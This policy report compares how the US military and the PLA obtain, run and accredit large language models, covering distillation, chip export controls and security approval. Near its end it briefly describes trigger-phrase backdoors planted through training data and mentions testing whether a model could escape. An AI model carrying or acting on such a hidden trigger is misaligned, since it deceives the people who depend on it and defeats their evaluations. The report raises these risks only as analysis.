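Open-weight models have some of the limits that Katsas saw in Claude. A unit that wants a better model has to wait for the developer to publish one, and Chinese laboratories do not publish everything. Alibaba has kept its Qwen-Max models closed, so the PLA would need the company's help to run one on its own network. Alibaba probably has much less room to refuse the PLA than Anthropic had to refuse the US military, but outsiders cannot check this because a refusal would be unlikely to reach a public court.

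### How far Chinese models trail

The most useful measure of the gap is how many months a Chinese model takes to match the level an American model has reached. By one such measurement, a cyber-exploit test that the two House committees described in November 2026, Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about five months behind a US model.

Five months is a short lag, but it comes from a test of one skill. Chinese models may be further behind or closer in other work, and the committees had reason to pick an alarming example. The figure is still more informative than the developers' own claims. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed that the model was on par with leading Western ones such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Cheung's Jamestown Foundation article, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. But developers choose which tests to publish, and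 a model can match a rival on those tests while being worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

The gap between the models that the two countries' soldiers use also differs from the gap between the countries' best models. Zhipu trailed by five months in the cyber test, but ChatGPT took longer than that to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI's announcement. A PLA unit that installed Zhipu's model in the week it came out could therefore have had a model about as strong as the one many American staff were using. However, US agencies can sometimes get a model before the public does. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company. A PLA unit may also be slow to install a model that is free to download, and it needs enough chips to run it.

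### Learning from American models

American companies do not sell their closed models to the PLA, but Chinese researchers can still learn from them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Some developers collect the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers, as well as the answers themselves. Reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, so copying it can save a great deal of money. Distillation is a standard technique, and companies often distil their own models. The American complaint is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

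Baptista's July 2026 review for Reuters covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. The fullest published example is a 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported that the researchers wanted a model to summarise software code but thought outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

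The team probably used GPT-3.5 to summarize ordinary code for training and intended the local model for the sensitive code. Reuters wrote that the team used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, but sending that code to OpenAI would have exposed the material the team was trying to protect. Cheung reports that the researchers found no significant differences between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

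The sources describe the unit differently. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA reserves unit numbers beginning with 96 for that force. Both could be true, since a missile force also needs people who handle intelligence and software. The numbering rule is the better evidence of the unit's branch.

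GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared. Cheung argues that Chinese papers come out one to two years after the work, so they describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and show the minimum that China can do now. But the delay could also mean that Chinese units no longer need American models for this kind of work. Chinese open-weight models overtook GPT-3.5 long ago, and a unit that wanted code summaries in 2026 could download one without involving an American company.

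Some of the 80 documents do not concern American models, or even language models. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video when their communications were cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Both are examples of distillation with obvious military value, but they are not evidence that the PLA depends on OpenAI or Anthropic. The figure of "more than 80" therefore overstates the number of military projects that copied American models.

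Some of the projects that used American models have only loose ties to the PLA. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training examples for a small text classifier, which they proposed for monitoring social media and moderating content. A Xidian University team working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used OpenAI's InstructGPT to write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and reported that their own model improved greatly.

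Three of Cheung's endnotes appear to be switched. The one for the North University study, for example, cites a paper on attacks against military vision models. Judging by the titles, the classifier study seems to be the one about sorting text on limited hardware. Cheung also writes that an institute of CETC, the state electronics company, "used the same techniques to build tools" for intelligence collection and tracing cyberattacks, but the cited paper is a survey of how others apply language models to cyber threats, which is weak evidence that the institute built anything.

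It is unclear whether distillation explains the quality of China's leading models. When a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences questioned several of them about their origins, Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. The team ranked both, along with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, among the models most likely to have learned from others. Deliberate copying would produce such answers, but so might ordinary training on web pages, which contain many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. Cheung's article calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI in its summary but "not decisive" in its conclusion, and this evidence better supports the second description.

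China's government rejects the American accusations. It says Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American firms have done similar things. Moonshot credited its own innovations for Kimi K3 and denied a Trump administration allegation that it had built the model by distillation. China's foreign ministry, the PLA and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the papers. Anthropic said that it does not sell access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, that it monitors for violations, and that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original.

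The Chinese legal scholar Han Shuo has proposed that Beijing create a compulsory licence allowing Chinese developers to distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. Han considers American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable because copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was also an attempt to override a company's refusal. But the American government has direct power over American laboratories, while a Chinese licence could not make OpenAI keep answering questions from China.

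### Better models or fewer conditions

The Pentagon has access to somewhat stronger models than the PLA, but it has to accept a supplier's terms or find a supplier with better terms, while the PLA can use its models as it likes. The gap in quality matters more for some tasks than others. A model that is five months behind can draft a patient record or translate a news report about as well as the best model. The lag could matter more in cyber operations, because a defender with the newer model may already have fixed the flaws that the older one can exploit.

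Suppliers have so far placed only narrow conditions on the Pentagon. The ones that caused a public break were Anthropic's two restrictions, and the department now has several suppliers who accept its wording. It could also make the same trade as the PLA for some of its work by running American open-weight models on its own machines. Reflection's inclusion among the eight companies suggests that the department wants this option, although its announcement does not explain the choice. The PLA, by contrast, cannot sign a contract for Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude on any terms.

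## Computing power for military AI

Access to a model is of little use without the chips to run it. Training a model, serving one to a large workforce and running one in a vehicle require vastly different numbers of chips.

Training a frontier model takes the most computing power. John Rizzo, a spokesman for the chip designer Nvidia, said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Companies train these models in both countries, and neither military appears to train its own. A shortage of training chips therefore affects a military indirectly, by weakening the models its suppliers offer.

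The number of chips needed to serve a model depends on how many users it has and how much it writes for each. On a drone, ship or command vehicle (the "edge"), the model may have to run on the computers on board, and the main limits are weight, heat and electrical power.

### What a million users would need

The Pentagon does not publish the figures needed to calculate GenAI.mil's computing needs, so this example uses assumed round numbers. It assumes that a million people each send a chatbot 20 requests a day, that each answer is 500 tokens long (a little under 400 words), and that a fifth of the day's requests arrive in the busiest hour. It also assumes that the model has about 700 billion weights and that a server with eight top-end chips can generate 5,000 tokens a second across all its users while also processing their prompts.

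Suppose a headquarters section of 50 people has the same habits but uses a smaller model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits instead of 16. This compression makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the weights then take up 35 gigabytes and fit easily on one Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Assume this chip can generate 200 tokens a second.

| | Service for a million users | One section of 50 |
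|---|---|---|
| Requests in the busiest hour | 4 million | 200 |
| Tokens written per second in that hour | About 556,000 | About 28 |
| Assumed speed | 5,000 a second per eight-chip server | 200 a second per chip |
| Chips needed | About 900 | 1 |

Actual speeds vary several-fold with the model, the chip and the software, and a real service would keep spare servers for breakdowns. The biggest uncertainty is how much the model writes. An agent that plans its work, uses other programs and checks the results might write 20 times as much per request as a chatbot. If every request went to such an agent, the million users would need about 18,000 chips. The 50-person section would need three chips, which would still fit in one server.

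### The Pentagon's capacity

The Pentagon gets most of its computing power for language models from commercial cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This means the department doesn't have to build everything itself, but it has to compete for chips with those companies' other customers.

In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, warned of a shortage of computing power. "We don't have the capacity. It's not just us; it's industry writ large," he said, according to Harper. He wanted the department to cut the cost of inference by no longer using larger models than a task needs.

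Ordinary chatbot use is unlikely to be the main cause of Stanley's worry. Through May, GenAI.mil's users sent about half a million prompts per weekday, a fortieth of the load in the example. On the same assumptions, two dozen chips could have handled the busiest hour. Long attached documents would raise that number, and use has grown since, but writing memos alone would hardly strain Google. Stanley said he was scared because "AI is getting put into everything", and he had just been talking about agents, which use far more computing power per request.

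Secrecy increases the need for computing power. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary, said at the same conference that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks, and into special access programs, which restrict information even more tightly. Chips on one network cannot take over work from another, so each network needs enough chips for its own peak demand. Even a network with ten users needs a whole server to run a large model.

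There seems to be no public figure for the number of AI chips in classified data centres or for the department's spending on running models. The department's contracts with four laboratories are capped at $200 million each, but the caps do not show how much computing power it has bought. The Army wants more capacity of its own. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that a call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals and that the Army was going ahead with data centres and factory upgrades. The data centres will add capacity only once they have power and chips.

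### The chips that PLA units have requested

In their April 2026 article, McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, and described three of them. Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government purchase records from 2019 through 2025 in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives his main figures.

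| Date | What the PLA body sought or bought | Step reached | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Requested | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100s for a research laboratory | Requested | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | One server with Nvidia H20s | Requested | McFaul and Bresnick |
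| Not given | A 474-node cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, about $55 million | Awarded | WireScreen |
| Not given | Rented chip time for the Joint Logistics Support Force, about $2.8 million | Awarded | WireScreen |

The three requests are small. Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary AI servers. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so 10 million core hours equal about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps ten or twenty servers. The supplier also had to be able to offer the Nvidia chips, but the article does not give a quantity. The H20 server was meant for simulating a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick thought this might involve modelling weapons, so it may have had nothing to do with language models.

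The awards WireScreen found are larger but harder to interpret. The university's cluster cost about $116,000 per node, well below the usual price of a server with eight H100s, so many of its nodes probably had older chips or ordinary processors. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the Joint Logistics Support Force could have rented the equivalent of about 160 chips for a year. The supplier, Paratera, keeps the chips in its own Chinese data centre and accepts jobs from the military, so there is no shipment to the military for American officials to block.

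More than 540 of the records name a specific AI chip. The A100, which the US barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 appears in 58. These are counts of records, not chips. The collection begins in 2019, so some of the A100 records may predate the ban. Not every buyer wanted the chips for language models. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

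Nvidia responded to the study by saying that the quantities were minuscule compared with the 100,000 chips in an advanced AI system. This is a good reason to doubt that the PLA is training a rival to ChatGPT on smuggled hardware, but it doesn't show that the PLA has too few chips to run models, since two servers can support a laboratory and a few hundred chips could support a large chatbot service.

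WireScreen also found failed tenders, shortages among suppliers, and shell companies set up to bid for a single restricted buyer, which suggests that the controls make American chips harder for the PLA to get. Nvidia's partner companies in China have also supplied organisations linked to the military, according to a Wire China investigation noted in *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), published by CSET, the Georgetown centre where McFaul and Bresnick work.

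### Huawei chips and the domestic-technology programme

Beijing wants to end this dependence through *xinchuang* (short for "information technology application innovation"), its programme for replacing foreign computers and software with Chinese ones. Huawei contributes Kunpeng processors, which do a server's general computing, and Ascend chips, which, like Nvidia's, do the heavy arithmetic of AI. Contractors such as 100 Trust already supply the PLA with servers that use both, and the Jamestown Foundation concluded from 100 Trust's sales that military demand for domestic AI hardware was already substantial.

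Many of the procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, but a domestic label may cover only part of a machine. WireScreen found that units often sought Nvidia chips inside server cases from Sugon or Inspur, two Chinese brands that the PLA approves, so that the purchase looked domestic. Counting the "domestic" servers in the notices would therefore overstate how much AI work the PLA does on Chinese chips.

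Software is one reason for the continued demand. Developers wrote most AI programs for Nvidia's chips first, so a laboratory can usually start work sooner on an H100 than on an Ascend. This advantage may shrink because the companies that make China's models are also moving to domestic chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more of them for inference, and Zhipu reportedly uses Huawei chips for training. When these companies adapt a model to Ascend, a PLA unit with Ascend servers can benefit from their work.

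### Testing the claims about DeepSeek

PLA researchers say DeepSeek has cut the computing power needed for advanced reasoning so much that it can run on Huawei's Ascend chips and even its Kirin phone processors. If they are right, a shortage of the best chips would matter much less to the PLA than to the Pentagon. No independent test of these claims on PLA hardware seems to be public, but parts of them can be checked against what DeepSeek has published about its models.

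The researchers' figure of 40 percent less energy is for training. A unit that downloads a finished model uses none of that energy, whichever estimate for GPT-4 is right, so the relevant figure for the PLA is the energy needed to run the model.

DeepSeek's large models save arithmetic through a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of a model's weights for each token. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. The server must still hold all of them in memory, which takes about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight H100 GPUs have 640 gigabytes in total, so the model doesn't quite fit without further compression. R1 also loses some of the saving in arithmetic because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, often at several times the length of the answer.

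The laboratory that requested sixteen H100s wanted to work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is presumably the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. It needs far less memory than the full R1 but gives weaker answers. It also does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token, because it lacks R1's mixture-of-experts design and uses every weight for every token.

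One H100 could run a compressed copy of that model for a small team, but the laboratory asked for sixteen, probably to fine-tune the models or run many experiments at once. A year and a half after the United States tightened its export controls, PLA researchers working with DeepSeek's efficient models still wanted some of the most advanced American chips.

The claim that DeepSeek is one-eighth the size of GPT-4 may refer to an older model, DeepSeek-V2. The most commonly repeated outside estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, had 236 billion, about an eighth as many, while R1 has more than a third as many.

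The PLA authors are right that DeepSeek made strong models cheaper to run, but they go too far in implying that cheap models remove the need for good chips. A force that can run each request at a tenth of the cost may send ten times as many. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation listed limited computing power and a shortage of training chips among the obstacles China still faced.

### The export rules in December 2026

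American rules treat selling chips to China separately from renting them to Chinese companies. After Washington banned sales of the A100 to China, Nvidia sold slower versions there, such as the A800, until Washington banned those too in October 2023. The H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100, has been under separate export rules since January 15, 2026.

Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications for licenses to sell H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as it did before. The seller must certify that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The sale must also comply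 with the controls on military users, which rule out the PLA as a customer.

BIS approved licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips companies had sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after their licences were approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

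Very few of these chips had arrived by the summer. The records, which cover December 2025 through May 2026, are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported. Chinese policy is part of the reason. Beijing also licenses imports case by case, and most of each company's American allowance must stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

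For years, US export controls did not cover renting chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent banned chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS announced a change that took effect on November 19.

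A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts qualifying American-owned customers.

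The threshold suits a rule aimed at companies that train large models. It is close to the 900 chips that could serve a million chatbot users, but a military unit that rents two servers through an intermediary would use about 2 percent of it. The rule also does not seem to cover rented chips already inside China, like those in the Joint Logistics Support Force's contract.

Congress may further restrict chip sales to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. None had become law by December 4, and H200 sales remained subject to case-by-case review.

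### Do American chips help the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA benefits from American chips both by obtaining some directly and by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* concludes that looser export controls would help China build and use military AI.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. Huang has an interest in selling to China. In November, Nvidia announced his resignation and then took him back in time for him to testify to Congress, according to Dille (2026), *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*.

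The procurement records are evidence against Huang's first claim, at least for laboratories and cyber units, which kept requesting Nvidia chips by name. He could still be right about weapons. A commander might accept an American chip in a research server but refuse one in a missile system, where a hidden flaw or a cut in supply would do more harm.

His claim that China does not need American chips is harder to judge. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they could not tell from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips, and nobody has published how many Ascend chips it owns. If Huawei can supply the PLA with a few thousand good chips, the military could run language models for a large part of the force without Nvidia. That many chips is a small share of what a country's AI industry uses, and a government can send them to its army first.

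The controls are more likely to matter for training. PLA units have asked for Alibaba's Qwen models, and BIS has approved chips for Alibaba. The ban on military users does not stop a company from training a model on licensed chips and publishing the weights for anyone to download. McFaul and Bresnick's case is therefore stronger when it concerns Chinese laboratories, where large numbers of chips make a difference, than when it rests on requests for a server or two.

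Supporters of the controls still need to show that slowing those laboratories would slow the PLA by a useful amount. A delay of some months might matter only in fields such as cyber operations. Tighter controls also give Chinese companies more reason to switch to Huawei. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (Select Committee on China, 2026) backs a bill that tries to address this by tying exports to what China can make itself, so that American chips would not fill a gap in Chinese production. Setting the export limit would require a reliable estimate of Huawei's output.

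## Security approval for sensitive and classified work

A unit that has a good model and enough chips still needs permission to use the model with military information. The process that grants this permission, called accreditation, is meant to protect the information and does little to establish whether the model's answers are good. The Pentagon publishes most of its accreditation rules. China publishes general secrecy laws, but the PLA has not disclosed how it approved any particular language model.

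### What accreditation protects

Leaks are the most familiar danger. An officer who pastes a sensitive report into the wrong system may never get it back. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, "Once it's in, it's part of the system." Accreditation also guards against tampering, in which an attacker alters the software, the model's weights or the documents the model draws on. A subtler problem is the mixing of information that has different access restrictions. A chatbot that searches a shared document store could quote a personnel file to someone not authorized to see it, or put secret material into an answer that its user then emails over an unclassified network.

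The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* points out that LLMs share many of these risks with older software. Its example is DeepSeek's public chatbot, which stores users' input on servers in China. The danger in that case comes from the servers, and a copy of the same model on a military's own isolated machines would send nothing to them.

An assessor can check encryption, logins and activity logs, but these checks do not show whether a language model's answers are right. A payroll program that miscalculates wages has a fault that someone will eventually fix, but a language model can invent a regulation while every part of the system works as designed. The Pentagon's AI website, announcing GenAI.mil, described the tools' certification as "making them secure for operational use". In accreditation, "operational use" means real work rather than testing, and the certification does not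 cover accuracy.

### The American path to approval

A company that wants to sell cloud services to the US government usually starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An independent assessor examines the service, and agencies can reuse the result instead of each starting again. FedRAMP used to grade services Low, Moderate or High, based on the harm a breach could do. It now calls these grades Classes B, C and D, and has added Class A for companies working towards a higher class (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

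The Pentagon adds its own requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, decides which Impact Level a cloud service meets. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* defines four levels.

| Level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Material approved for public release, and some that needs only minimal access control |
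| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) |
| IL5 | CUI and national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |

*The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes controlled unclassified information (CUI) as sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards. National security systems are those that support intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The cloud security levels omit 1 and 3 because the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) merged them into levels 2 and 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

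DISA grants a "provisional authorization" to a particular service, not to the company that sells it. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists Google's cloud platform at IL5 but its office suite, Workspace, at IL4. Customers at IL5 must also use a Google product that enforces certain security settings, so a unit that configured the cloud differently would fall outside the approval. IL6 requires more separation, with dedicated infrastructure at every site that hosts the data, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, an explainer by a company that assesses such systems.

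DISA's public list on the DoD Cyber Exchange also includes services that have only an interim authority to test. DISA marks them "Not Authorized for Operational Use".

A unit that builds a chatbot on an approved cloud needs an authority to operate (ATO) for the whole system, including the model, the logins, the document store and any links to other programs. A senior official reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes DISA's authorization as a reusable certification that speeds up this process, but it does not replace the unit's own review.

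Finally, other services have to accept the system. Under a practice called reciprocity, they are supposed to reuse each other's security evidence, but whoever is responsible for a network can still refuse to let a system connect.

### Changes since 2025

Language models change every few months, which makes them hard to assess through a process based on a written description of a system at one moment. FedRAMP announced a new direction in March 2025 and released its new rules on June 24, 2026, according to its record of changes (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, and require providers to use automation to keep their evidence current as a service changes, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026 consolidated rules*. The older certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

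FedRAMP also gave AI services priority. It published the criteria in August 2025 and put ChatGPT on the priority list on September 2. The new method, FedRAMP 20x, has been slower to reach the most sensitive work. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on November 2, 2026, and has planned only a pilot for Class D, due by March 2027.

The Pentagon has been trying to speed up its own reviews. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* gives the official account of one such effort. Congress has also directed the CDAO to build a department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI, according to The Cipher Brief. The framework could test both how models behave and how well the department protects the data around them, but defence analysts told the publication that the law falls well short of the enforceable rules the military needs.

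### NIPRGPT and the Army's block

The Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT had an authority to operate when the Army blocked it in April 2025. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes an IL5 system that independent assessors had checked against national security standards. A certified red team had attacked the infrastructure and the models to find weaknesses. The system encrypted and logged what users typed, and DISA monitored it for attacks. Users could not enter classified material, export-controlled data, health records or personally identifiable information.

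The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, gave the Army's reasons in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He praised NIPRGPT as a training tool but said "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. The Air Force's rules already barred personal information, but a rule does not stop a clerk from pasting in a spreadsheet of names, which may be what worried Garciga. The FAQ does not list contract data among the barred types, so the two services may have disagreed about how much protection that data needed.

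Garciga also pointed out that the Army's legal duties to keep official records and release them under the Freedom of Information Act still apply when it uses a chatbot. He had just signed a policy applying those rules to AI. Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the block was part of a move from experiments to "doing AI for real".

The Army had a replacement for NIPRGPT to promote, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, it runs on the commercial platform of Ask Sage, which received a contract with a $49 million ceiling. Garciga dated the decision on NIPRGPT to April, and the workspace went online in May. The Army's concerns may still be valid, but outsiders cannot weigh them because the details of NIPRGPT's design and accreditation are controlled information. The Air Force's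 FAQ reads like a reply to *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns* (Waterman, 2025), which reported the block two weeks before the FAQ was cleared for release on July 8, 2025.

Blocking an approved tool also creates a security risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Air Force leaders introduced NIPRGPT to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorised systems. Any Army user who lost access to it in April and could not yet open the workspace might have gone back to a public chatbot.

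The two services could agree on the facts and still reach different decisions. An authority to operate means that one official has accepted a certain risk for one organisation, and another official can read the same evidence and decline. GenAI.mil reduces this problem by giving the services one platform to accept, but it has not replaced every other system. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Army's CamoGPT can handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) and certain classified information.

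### Testing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil

Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information (CUI) began in February 2026. Engineers built it in an environment separate from the commercial product, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it.

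The system then has to satisfy two agencies. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. In June an OpenAI official expected the tool to arrive in early July, but the department released it on August 31. Neither OpenAI nor the department seems to have published what the testers found, so it is unclear whether they found a serious flaw or the work just took longer than expected.

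According to the Department of War, ChatGPT Mil may handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5), and the department expects staff to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. It may not handle classified information. Fortune (2026) reported that the service keeps data within its own environment. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use models on the portal for combat, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs connectivity and computing power.

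Users may face restrictions beyond those set by a tool's Impact Level. NIPRGPT also operated at IL5, yet the Air Force barred users from entering personal, health and export-controlled data, all of which can be CUI. The department's announcement of ChatGPT Mil lists no such exclusions, but they could appear in the terms users accept at login.

### What open sources show about the PLA

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets requires organisations to protect a classified computer system according to the secrecy of the information it holds. The grades of protection match the country's three levels of classification, usually translated as secret, confidential and top secret. A system must pass an inspection before use, and the law restricts connections between classified systems and the internet. The Ministry of Public Security runs a separate five-level scheme for unclassified systems.

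The law leaves the Central Military Commission to write the armed forces' own secrecy rules, so the PLA's grades and inspections may differ from the civilian ones. The PLA probably has a comparable process, but this is an inference from how secretive it is.

The checks on suppliers are easier to see. A company needs a secrecy qualification to do classified military work, and the Jamestown Foundation found that 100 Trust, the private server supplier in Shanxi, is eligible for such projects. The qualification concerns the company's ability to keep secrets. It does not certify that a particular chatbot is secure or guarantee that the company deals honestly. In February 2026, a notice on the PLA's procurement platform barred 100 Trust from military purchasing for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials.

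Many purchase documents also call for domestic hardware and software, which lowers the risk that a foreign supplier has tampered with the equipment or will cut off support. But WireScreen's records of Nvidia purchases show that the PLA does not apply this rule everywhere, and domestic equipment does not prevent leaks caused by badly set permissions.

The clearest evidence about isolation is the request for comments, apparently from May 2026, on running four Chinese model families on an internal military network without internet access. The notice shows only what the buyer wanted. On such a network, the developers could not see what users typed or change the models remotely. Staff or a contractor would probably carry the weights in on storage devices, and a security office would probably inspect the system before anyone used it, though this is an inference. IANS did not report the network's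 classification, which may be no higher than NIPRNet's. It also did not report which office would approve the system or whether any of the four families had passed a test.

### What isolation saves

The two militaries have to perform many of the same functions, even where the paperwork differs.

| Function | United States | PLA | Basis for the PLA entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the supplier | FedRAMP and DISA assess the cloud service | The contractor needs a secrecy qualification | Documented |
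| Approve the system | An official signs an authority to operate | A security office inspects it | Inferred from civilian law |
| Keep outsiders out | Access controls, with dedicated infrastructure at IL6 | No internet connection | One unit's request |
| Bring in a new version | The department and its cloud providers test it before use | Staff carry in new weights | Inferred |
| Examine the model's behaviour | Red teams and the NSA; results mostly unpublished | Researchers call for verification | Procedure unknown |

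Running downloaded weights on an isolated network shortens the first of these tasks, because no outside cloud company holds the data or needs to have its data centres, staff and logs examined. This saves the most time for office work, where the Pentagon uses commercial clouds, and less for secret work, where American suppliers also have to install their models in separate facilities. A PLA unit may still need a contractor to set up the servers, and the contractor's engineers could copy data or make mistakes.

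A cloud provider can repair a software flaw across thousands of servers, but on an isolated network someone has to bring in, check and install each repair or new model. A unit that skips this work keeps an old model on software with known weaknesses, which an insider or an infected storage device could exploit. One advantage of leaving the model unchanged is that earlier test results remain valid.

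Isolated models also need fresh information. An intelligence office that wants summaries of foreign news must move that news from the internet to the closed network, and every transfer could bring in malicious software. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably spread by USB drive to computers with no internet connection. If the office also needs to move answers out of the closed network, someone must make sure that no secrets leave with them.

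Isolating a model also does not make it easier to understand. A unit can confirm that its copy matches the file the developer published, but not what the developer trained the model to do. A developer, or someone who slipped text into the training data, could in principle make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input. In arguing for limits on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same difficulty applies to any large model, including closed American ones, whose weights Pentagon testers may not be free to study.

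### Risks that remain after approval

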